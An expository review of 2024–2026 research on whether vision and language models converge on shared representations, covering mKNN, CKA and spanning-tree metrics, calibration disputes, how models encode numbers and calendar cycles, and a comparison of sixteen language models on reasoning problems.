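Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are local in any useful sense. If the collection contains only a few cars, a car's nearest neighbour will be another car in both models because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model, so the neighbours would no longer match even though both are reasonable.

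The team, which included the sceptic Alexei Efros, kept the 1,024 original pictures and captions as queries and increased the number of candidate neighbours to 15 million. For DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. When k grew to stay at 1% of the candidates, overlap hardly changed.

Some fall is expected, because picking the same ten items out of millions is harder. But scores fell much less for pairs of models that received the same kind of data. With up to a million candidates, the k = 1 score of two vision models or two language models fell by at most half, while the score of the vision and language models fell about fiftyfold. Having Gemini rewrite the captions at about 500 words each raised the scores but didn't prevent the fall. With a million or more candidates, most of the remaining matches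 were near-duplicate pictures that the team's filter had missed.

A score of 0.008 with 15 million candidates is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce. (The paper gives 800, which is the figure for chance with a million candidates.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Their point counts against the claim that vision and language models share one representation. It counts much less against shared concepts, since sharing the concept of a car requires models to separate cars from other things but doesn't require them to rank all cars in the same order.

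Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to a change of scale, because a fixed k covers shorter distances as the collection grows. They tested this with k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO, a different collection. Each tenfold increase in size divided the typical score by about 3.7 for a vision model paired with a language model, by 1.6 for two vision models, and by only 1.02 for copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. For unrelated representations, it would divide the score by ten. The choice of scale explains why the original and later scores can both be correct, but the differences between kinds of pair come from the models.

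Part of the fall, though, does come from the method. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with a dozen generated pictures for each caption and added the pictures one by one. The ten-neighbour mKNN score dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, because a picture's nearest neighbours were now other pictures of the same caption, while the caption's neighbours had to be different captions. CKA and RSA scores barely changed. A low mKNN score can therefore result simply from several pictures fitting one caption equally well.

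The team also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. They fitted a line to the models Huh and colleagues had used, then used R² to measure how well it predicted the alignment scores of models released since. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. When the team measured ability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, because alignment with DINOv2 had levelled off. With two tests closer to predicting ordinary text, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so part of the trend continued. The vision model, which was the same throughout, may have limited the scores, although alignment also levelled off with the three other sizes of DINOv2.

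### Language models compared with one another

The most important result for language models in *Back into Plato's Cave* comes from a control. Koepke and colleagues measured how well models agree when they receive the same kind of data, to find out how high a score between pictures and captions could reasonably be. They used ImageNet photographs, labeled with 1,000 classes, and captions Gemini wrote for them. They computed RSA separately within each class, such as golden retrievers, and averaged the scores over the classes.

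Agreement among six language models from different families ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The models had the same broad categories and ranked the items within a category by similarity in nearly the same order. The collapse at k = 10 came from comparing captions with pictures, so it shows little about language models as a group.

Agreement between vision and language models was clearly weaker, and it stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

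| What the score compares | Vision–language agreement, as a share of agreement between vision models |
|---|---|
| Overall arrangement, dominated by the strongest directions (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Order of all pairwise distances (RSA) | 51–58% |
| Order of distances within a class | 77–85% |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. The last row fits this conclusion less well than the first two, because the order within a class is a detail, yet its gap is smaller than the gap for the order over all photographs. A lower ceiling within classes may explain part of the smaller gap.

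Their other evidence is stronger. They reduced each model's representations to their few strongest directions of variation and recomputed RSA. For a vision model and a language model, the score peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. For two vision models or two language models, it fell by at most 0.02. The remaining directions still affected how each model ordered the items, so they weren't noise. Vision and language models therefore seem to share a few broad contrasts, while two language models share much more.

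It is less clear what the 0.94 to 0.98 agreement shows about the world. All six models processed the same captions, all written by Gemini, and almost any text-processing system would represent two captions as similar if they shared many words. Agreement also varied with the wording. On the 1,024 Wikipedia items, language models agreed at 0.92 to 0.99 with Gemini's captions, but one pair from different families dropped to 0.75 with the original short captions. Ranking the captions by a simple count of shared words would show how much of the agreement requires learned concepts.

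Agreement between models is therefore limited as evidence of natural concepts. Language models agree with each other in detail, but shared training text could explain this. Their agreement with vision models is harder to explain that way, but it covers only the coarser part of what language models have in common.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger's comparison of mKNN with CKA changed two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. Either change could explain why the two metrics show different trends.

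To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores the size of distances, so they chose the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For n items, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. In the earlier example with five words, models A and B have the same tree (cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–car, car–truck) and score 1, although their neighbour overlap was 0.7.

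On the 204 pairs of vision and language models, tree overlap rose with ability after calibration, much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. The team then kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. As τ fell from 1 to 0.1 and 0.01, neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value, and tree overlap to 83%, 35% and 5.5%. The growth with ability also flattened. They found the same pattern with videos and text, and concluded that models converge on relations among items, both local and global, much more than on distances.

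At the strictest setting, τ = 0.01, a shared neighbour counts for 0.37 if its distance differs by 1%, and for less than 0.01 if it differs by 5%. You et al. acknowledge that a stricter rule has to lower the score, so they rely on the flattening trend. It would help to compare two vision models under the same rule, as Koepke did for neighbours.

The evidence for convergence on global structure is also thin, because the overlap between minimum spanning trees mostly measures shared nearest neighbours. If no two distances are equal, an item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree. If a tree lacked that link, adding it would create a loop, and removing the loop's other link to the item, which is longer, would leave a shorter tree. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared.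 The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but it has not been established that they match better in larger models.

### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that the earlier papers disagree largely because they applied tests of different strength. From strongest to weakest, two models could have:

- the same distances between all items
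- the same distances after rescaling one model
- the same order of all distances, from the closest pair to the most distant
- the same ranking of the other items as seen from each item
- the same k nearest neighbours for each item

Exact agreement on any line implies agreement on every line below it, but not on those above. CKA depends on the second line and mKNN on the last. The spanning tree depends on the third, but it neither determines the neighbour sets nor can be derived from them. The idealised learners in the Platonic argument agree on the first line, but the evidence for the hypothesis came from the last.

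Two models could fail the stronger tests even if they order distances the same way. Squaring every distance, for example, would leave all the neighbours in place but change CKA. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for an order-preserving rule that would turn a vision model's distances into a language model's. Beyond a straight-line fit, the best such rule explained a median of only 0.04% and 0.12% of the mismatch at the two depths they tested. So vision and language models order the distances differently, which agrees with the low RSA scores on ImageNet.

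Even so, two models that learned the same things can differ in their distances because of a training detail unrelated to the data. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and rebuild it, on data from the same source. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs passed their tests for neighbours, distances or CKA, however large the training sample was. The random starting weights had stretched the representation in different directions, and the output layer had compensated. Adding a small penalty on large weights made the pairs agree reliably with 4,096 or more training examples.

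### Did calibration erase the trend?

The most direct challenge to the Aristotelian hypothesis concerns the calibration. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold τ follows the largest baseline among all the layers, which can grow with model size. The layer with that baseline needn't be the one that produced the raw score. Suppose a small model has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.55 and 0.35. The larger model has the higher raw score, but after calibration it scores 0.31 and the small model scores 0.375.

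The calibration was repeated within four families of language models. The trend here is the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Weights | Trend in raw CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

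The trend persisted in Pythia, where each doubling in size raised the raw score by 0.024 and the threshold by only 0.006. In the other three families, the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, at either the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

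The question could still be settled either way, because their own evidence is limited. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, as it should if the search over layers were the whole problem. The trend was instead −0.88.

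Calibration should hardly affect the unbiased version of CKA, because its baseline is zero at any width and, by Shi's formula, shuffled scores on 1,024 items vary by only about 0.0014. In the four families, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. These results are hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues reported.

How researchers prepare the vectors may matter even more. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before scaling every vector to the same length. With that preparation, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. So even the mKNN trend, which had persisted after every other correction, can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme activations. It is well established that vision and language models agree more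 than chance, but much less certain that they agree more as they improve.

### Shared attributes as an explanation

If models agree on neighbours more than on distances, there should be a reason. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that models represent each object as a sum of its attributes:

f(x) = A(z ∘ m) + noise

Here z is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes the object has, m gives their strengths, ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the directions that the model uses for the attributes. Only z is the same for every model. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two objects is roughly

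f(x₁)·f(x₂) ≈ Σ m₁ᵢ m₂ᵢ, summed over the attributes i that they share

A dalmatian and a leopard might share the features "spotted" and "outdoors", while a dalmatian and a sofa share none. If every feature has strength 1, the dalmatian's similarity is 2 to the leopard and 0 to the sofa. In a model where "spotted" has half that strength, the similarities are 1.25 and 0. The distances have changed, but the leopard is still the dalmatian's nearest neighbour.

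The theory predicts that models will match better once the attributes are extracted. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations of captioned photographs. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for the latents than for the original vectors, especially between pictures and text, and most of the exceptions involved two models of the same kind of data. This doesn't show that the latents are the attributes, because the team had discarded latents that were active on more than 10% of the items, and removing what most items have in common may itself increase the overlap. Subtracting each model's average vector was enough to raise the overlap for every pair of models.

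They also offer a different explanation of why wider models score higher on CKA. A wider model can make its attribute directions more nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less, and the resulting similarity would be real. In their autoencoders, latent directions did overlap less in wider models. But Gröger and colleagues had found that the chance baseline rose with width in real vision models too, when measured on a fixed set of pictures (a correlation of 0.88). Both effects may be present, and a raw CKA score can't separate them.

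Their result on word frequency bears most directly on natural concepts. They compared language models with text embedding models on common English words and found that agreement fell as words became rarer, roughly linearly with 1/√(frequency). The error of an average scales the same way with sample size. The pattern remained when they used only words that every model encodes as a single token, or only one part of speech. How strongly models agree on a concept may therefore depend on how often people write about it. A convention such as "Tuesday" could look more universal than an animal such as "quokka" because it appears more often in text.

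### What each measure can show

| Measure | What a high score supports | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CKA | Very little if the models are wide and the inputs few | Whether the models are related at all |
| Calibrated CKA | The overall arrangements are related beyond chance | Whether similarity grows with size, since that depends on the layers and the preparation of the vectors |
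| mKNN, 10 neighbours among about 1,000 items | Similar items end up in the same broad groups | Whether the models agree on finer distinctions or on distances |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours among millions | Agreement on fine detail | A low score doesn't rule out shared categories, and can arise because several pictures fit one caption |
| mKNN, nearest 1% of the items | Agreement on broad groups, comparable across collections of different sizes | Whether the models agree within those groups |
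| Spanning-tree overlap | Mostly that items have the same nearest neighbour | Whether links between distant groups converge |
| Overlap weighted by distance | Shared neighbours are also about equally far away | A low score may reflect how the models were trained and not what they learned |
| RSA within a class | Similar items have the same finer order | Whether that order comes from the world or from the wording of shared text |
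| mKNN on sparse autoencoder latents | The models may share sparse features | Whether the latents are attributes of the objects |

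## How models represent numbers

Numbers are a useful test of what agreement between models can show, because we already know which properties of numbers depend on notation. Seventeen is odd however people write it, but it ends in 7 only in base ten. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of property in how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. They found one pattern in every model they examined, and a more useful structure in only some of them.

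Token embeddings are the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. Llama 3's tokenizer gives every whole number below 1,000 its own token. The model therefore receives 375 as a single unit, and nothing in that unit shows that the number ends in 5.

### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

A Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each possible interval. For N numbers with embeddings e(n), it is

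F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

where ν is a frequency and 1/ν is the matching period. The power at that period is ‖F(ν)‖². At period 2 the last factor alternates between 1 and −1, so the power measures how far the even numbers differ from the odd ones. At period 10 the factor goes once round a circle every ten numbers, so numbers with the same last digit reinforce one another.

Suppose a small corpus contains every number from 0 to 19 once, except that 0 and 10 appear five times each because people like round numbers. We can transform the counts as if each were an embedding with a single entry.

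| Period | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 5 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

The peaks at periods 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 are harmonics of the peak at period 10. The only regularity in the corpus is that multiples of ten are more common than other numbers. This produces a peak at period 2 even though 2, 4, 6 and 8 are no more common than 3, 5, 7 and 9, so that peak alone does not establish a general difference in frequency between even and odd numbers.

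Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in state-space models such as Mamba, and in word vectors such as GloVe and FastText. The peaks also appeared in LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. An earlier paper from the same group, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), reported peaks at 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL.

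In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured the agreement directly in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model. RSA scores were higher for number tokens than for a random sample of 1,000 tokens for every pair of models compared. The researchers describe the representations as almost perfectly universal.

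But Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in the raw counts of number tokens in their training text. A model could therefore reproduce the peaks by recording little more than how common each number is.

### When a probe can read the remainder

To find out whether the embeddings contain anything more useful, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that here tries to predict a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding. For T = 2 the remainder shows whether the number is even, and for T = 10 it is the last digit. They scored the probes on numbers held out of the probe's training, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

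κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0% means the probe does no better than chance, and 100% means it is always right. When the probe predicts last digits, a κ of 85% means it is right for 86.5% of numbers.

Among several models of similar size trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, a transformer scored 96 for parity and 85 for last digits. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM scored at chance on both, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

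A peak can be useless to a probe because it depends only on averages. Group the numbers by their remainder r, and let μᵣ be the average embedding of a group and μ the average of all the numbers. The total power at period T and its overtones is then

Φ = (N/T) Σᵣ ‖μᵣ − μ‖²

This formula does not depend on how widely the members of a group spread around the group's average. A small version of the construction in Fu's proof shows why that matters. It has six numbers and two possible embeddings, each with one entry.

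| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First embedding | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Second embedding | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

In both embeddings the odd numbers average exactly 1 more than the even ones, so the power at period 2 is 1.5 in each. A cut-off at 0.6 separates odd from even perfectly in the first embedding. In the second, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best cut-off classifies only four of the six numbers correctly. If that pattern continued to 999, the best cut-off would classify 50.1% of them correctly.

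Raw counts fail for much the same reason. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours, but small numbers are also more common than large ones, so a count alone can't distinguish a multiple of ten from a smaller number that isn't round.

With many dimensions, a probe can find a direction in which groups of numbers with the same last digit are far apart compared with the scatter within each group. Fu and colleagues found that the highest ratio of separation to scatter in the LSTM was about a hundredth of the transformer's. The LSTM's periodic signal lay largely along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also varied a lot.

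Their theorem also states that no linear probe can beat chance if the power at period T and its overtones is zero, which is slightly too strong. If four even numbers are at −3, 1, 1 and 1 and four odd numbers are all at 0, the two averages are equal, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. The theorem holds for logistic regression, their main probe, because its best fit ignores the embedding when all the group averages are equal. So a peak is necessary but not sufficient for the kind of readable structure they measured.

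### What the readable structure depends on

Fu and colleagues then changed the training text and kept the transformer the same. The peaks remained after every change, but the probe did not always score well on last digits.

| Training text | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact with one another | 77 |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72 |
| No number can interact with another | 45 |
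| The model sees two tokens at a time | 41 |
| Runs of numbers from other documents take the place of the original ones | 29 |
| A random number, drawn according to the overall frequencies, takes the place of each original one | about 0 |

The last row supports the suspicion about counts. Its text preserves only how often each number occurs, which was enough to produce the peaks but not to make last digits readable. The other rows show that a model learns about last digits from both the words around a number and other numbers nearby.

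The architecture and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights during training) matter too. The scores of 85 and 78 are for models trained with an optimiser called Muon, while the LSTM was trained with the more common AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer still scored 72 and Gated DeltaNet 70, so the optimiser doesn't explain the LSTM's failure. Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW, at 80 against 77. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the LSTM's scores from chance to 85 for parity and 39 for last digits.

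The readable structure also seems to be useful. When the researchers trained the models further on adding six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the transformer that had learned from the original text improved much faster than the one that had learned from randomly drawn numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else that text teaches about numbers, including which are larger, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the structure.

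A model can also acquire the structure without reading any prose. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on nothing but addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits. The tokenizer splits long numbers into chunks of three digits, so to add 123,456 and 700,900 the model has to work out the last chunk as

(456 + 900) mod 1000 = 356

and carry 1. Every chunk of every answer is a remainder after division by 1,000, which is 2³ × 5³. Both optimisers produced almost perfect probes for 2, 5 and 10.

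When all numbers and answers were below 1,000, each fitted into one token and no sum wrapped around. The peaks then varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. The structure also did not appear for six-digit addition when the tokenizer gave most six-digit numbers their own token.

Addition problems and web pages are very different training data, so similar structure in models trained on each is stronger evidence of robustness than similar structure in two models trained on the same text. The similarity can't be due only to the habits of people who write prose. But numbers in both sources are in base ten, so the comparison can't show whether the structure would also appear with another notation.

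### Circles of days and months

Models arrange days of the week and months periodically, as they do numbers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents that pointed in similar directions and looked at the spaces they spanned. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days lay around one circle in calendar order, and the months around another. They found the same circles in Llama 3 8B by examining its activations on calendar questions.

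Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles from word counts. They start from roughly the pointwise mutual information (PMI) also used in the Platonic argument. They assume that the PMI of two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and February appear together about as often as June and July.

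Four seasons are enough to show the idea. Suppose the PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. A word-embedding model looks for vectors whose inner products match these values, and one solution is

winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1)

which puts the seasons at equal intervals round a circle. With twelve months, the vector for month m begins

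(a cos(2πm/12), a sin(2πm/12), …)

and continues with faster waves, usually of smaller amplitude. The circle follows from the symmetry of the counts, so any model that captures these counts well should learn it, whatever its architecture.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all the statistics on how often months occur together. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The month circle therefore reflects the seasons as well as the habit of listing months in order. Dividing the year into twelve months is a human choice, as is the seven-day week, whose days also form a circle.

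Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the derivation to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They recovered a rough map of the sky from word counts in four old astronomy books, with an average cosine of 0.55 between the objects' estimated and true directions. They also recovered the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of musical keys, from chord counts in Bach's chorales. The same mathematics can recover both the positions of stars and the conventions of a musical style, so a neat geometric arrangement isn't evidence that its subject exists apart from people.

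### Having a circle and using it

All three models in Engels's study had the circles, but they differed greatly in what they could do with them. The researchers asked the models questions such as which month comes four months after January.

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

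GPT-2 has the same circular pattern as Mistral and Llama but can't use it for this task. In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved one day's representation to another day's place on the circle, and the models' answers tended to change to match. The researchers took this as evidence that the two models use the circles to calculate.

Later work suggests a more limited role. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered 14 and never named a month. The sum relied on 28 neurons in one layer, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12. Silencing these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition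 from 95% to 24%.

The two results are compatible if the circle represents the month given in the question and a general addition mechanism does the arithmetic. Changing the month represented on the circle would then change the answer, even though the model doesn't add by moving around the circle.

It is also doubtful that the space between two weekdays on the circle represents the time between them, because the weekdays behave like seven separate points. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts Monday's vector towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B the time of day shifts a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as far. Moving a weekday's vector halfway to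 the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

### Arithmetic or notation?

Even when probes can read remainders from a model, which remainders they can read reflects base ten. Fu and colleagues probed eight published models, including these four.

| Model | κ for 2 | κ for 10 | κ for 3 | κ for 7 | κ for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 99 | 100 | −4 | −9 | −7 |
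| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 74 | −10 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | −10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 92 |

The last digit of a number could be read from all eight models' representations, but only DeepSeek-V3 came close to this for the remainder after division by nine. Ten is not mathematically more special than nine, yet ranking number concepts by how many models share them would put "ends in 0" well above "divisible by 9", although only the second is independent of notation. The DeepSeek-V3 result is encouraging because it suggests that larger or newer models may also learn divisions that decimal notation doesn't make obvious.

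*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found the same bias toward base ten deeper inside two models. Levy and Geva trained probes to reconstruct a number digit by digit in various bases. In base ten, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20%. The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. When the correct answer to a sum was 833, an error such as 823 or 633 was more likely than 834. Levy and Geva suggest that this bias comes from the training data.

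Parity is a less obvious case. An even number of apples divides into pairs in any notation, so parity is a good candidate for a concept that doesn't depend on human convention. But base ten also makes parity unusually easy to learn, because you can tell from the last digit whether a number is even. In base 15 you couldn't, since fifteen and thirty would both end in 0 but only thirty is even.

Fu and colleagues also tested models that learned only six-digit addition, using different number bases. In base 10, probes perfectly recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they did so modulo 3, 5 and 15. The readable remainders therefore depended on the notation, with parity readable in base 10 but not in base 15. In base 16 the probes recovered no remainders, even though the last digit reveals parity. The researchers attribute this to 10 and 15 splitting into factors with no common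 divisor, while 16 = 2⁴ doesn't. This explanation seems incomplete, because they also cite networks that learned periodic structure from addition modulo 113, which is prime and so can't be split this way either.

A version of this experiment with ordinary text would be more informative about language models, but researchers would have to change more than the numerals. If every number up to 999 still had its own token, changing 375 to its base-15 form, 1A0, would only rename a token, and the model would learn the same thing as before. The change would affect only longer numbers, which the tokenizer would now split into chunks of three base-15 digits. Researchers would also need to change the rounded numbers in the text. People who counted in fifteens would be less likely to write "about 200" and more likely to write "about 225", which is 100 in base 15.

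Changing the notation and the rounding, first separately and then together, would distinguish three explanations. The table lists the remainders a probe should be able to read under each one.

| Explanation | Only the notation changes | Only the rounding changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn people's rounding habits | 2, 5, 10 | 3, 5, 15 | 3, 5, 15 |
| Models learn from how long numbers split into chunks | 3, 5, 15 | 2, 5, 10 | 3, 5, 15 |
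| Parity helps with prediction in any notation | includes 2 | includes 2 | includes 2 |

Researchers would also have to convert number words such as "twenty" and endings such as the "st" in "21st", which would otherwise reveal the old base, along with prices and percentages, which also follow base ten. They should then train several architectures on each version of the text. Models trained on the same version might well agree, on ten for one version and on fifteen for another, so the informative comparison is between versions. If parity could still be read from the models after both the notation and the rounding had changed, base ten could no longer explain why so many models represent it.

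## Sixteen language models and what they have in common

Every model in the studies of numbers had learned from people who count in tens, which could explain why they all represent last digits. For most concepts, it is harder to tell whether models agree because they share a source. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 800 reasoning problems. They concluded that models with similar representations mostly don't reason in similar ways.

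The problems came in equal numbers from four collections covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The researchers recorded each model's vector for the last token of the prompt at every layer and compared the models with linear CKA. Most of their results are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

### Hard problems and easy ones

The models' representations were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hardest problems, which at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easiest, which at least 10 solved. Neighbour overlap (mKNN) was also higher on the hardest problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. If models agreed because they had all found the right way to represent the world, one would expect more agreement on the problems they solve.

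The result depends on the subject, though. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday situations, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average 0.02, well below the 0.067 for all the problems together. Part of the overall difference may therefore come from the mix of subjects. Almost any model will separate arithmetic from science questions, so a more varied set of problems has more obvious distinctions for models to share.

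Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems a model spreads its attention more evenly over the prompt, so different models end up with similar averages of the same words. In six models, the evenness of attention correlated moderately with difficulty. But prompt length could explain this correlation, because longer prompts let attention spread further and may also pose harder problems.

### Early and late layers

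For the second comparison, the researchers trained a probe on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They split each model at the first layer where the probe beat chance. CKA averaged 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that models encode a problem similarly but work out the answer differently.

Late layers also determine the first token of the reply. If one model opens with the letter of its answer and another with a sentence about the problem, their late vectors will vary in different ways from problem to problem, even if the models reason identically. In a separate analysis, the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

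### Removing the shared information

The third comparison tested whether information that models share affects their answers:

1. Train a linear probe to predict from one model's vectors whether that model will answer correctly.
2. Apply the same probe to another model's vectors, to see whether the information is shared.
3. Find the directions that the probe relies on most, and remove them from the model's vectors as it works on a problem.
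4. Count how many of its answers change.

If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, step 3 replaces a vector x with

x′ = x − VVᵀx

For x = (3, 4) and the single direction (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4).

The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions changed only 1.5% of answers. Usama and Chang call the shared information epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

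The 1.5% figure comes from the five problems that all 14 models solved, so it represents about one changed answer out of at most 70. On a larger set the figure was 5.5%, but the researchers report no control in which they removed random directions, so it is unclear how much of the change any disturbance would have caused.

This kind of information should also produce a low figure. A teacher can often tell from a student's hesitation that an answer will be wrong, but hiding the hesitation wouldn't change the answer. The test therefore has little bearing on features for medicine or Canada. But in GPT-2, silencing the neurons that recur across copies raised the model's error, so some shared structure does affect what models write.

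### Why untrained networks agree

Networks with random weights were more alike than the trained models. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, and their neighbour overlap was 0.592, compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that the transformer architecture makes models alike and that training makes them less so.

They used plain CKA, which is not corrected for chance and is high for wide vectors whatever they represent. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites a formula by which two unrelated tables of random numbers for 800 problems would score about 0.72 with 2,048 columns and 0.84 with 4,096. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to representations raised plain CKA but not a corrected version.

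Training may also change the chance level by changing how many directions a model uses. Suppose the chance level were 0.06 for the trained models and 0.75 for the untrained ones. Calibrating the scores against these levels would reverse their order, giving 0.59 for the trained models and 0.46 for the untrained ones.

The inputs explain the neighbour overlap better than chance does, because unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of image networks on 20 pictures. Two networks with randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it with further training had 0.95. When the researchers subtracted the part of each network's similarity table that they could predict from the pictures, the scores fell to 0.43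 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

A random network tends to keep similar inputs close together, so two prompts that share many words will probably get similar vectors in almost any untrained transformer. The baseline therefore shows that models can get high scores without having learned anything, which is a good reason to distrust raw scores. It doesn't show that training makes models less alike, since training could replace agreement based on shared words with agreement based on meaning. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help to settle this, because the two should resemble each other if the trained models' agreement comes mostly from the architecture.

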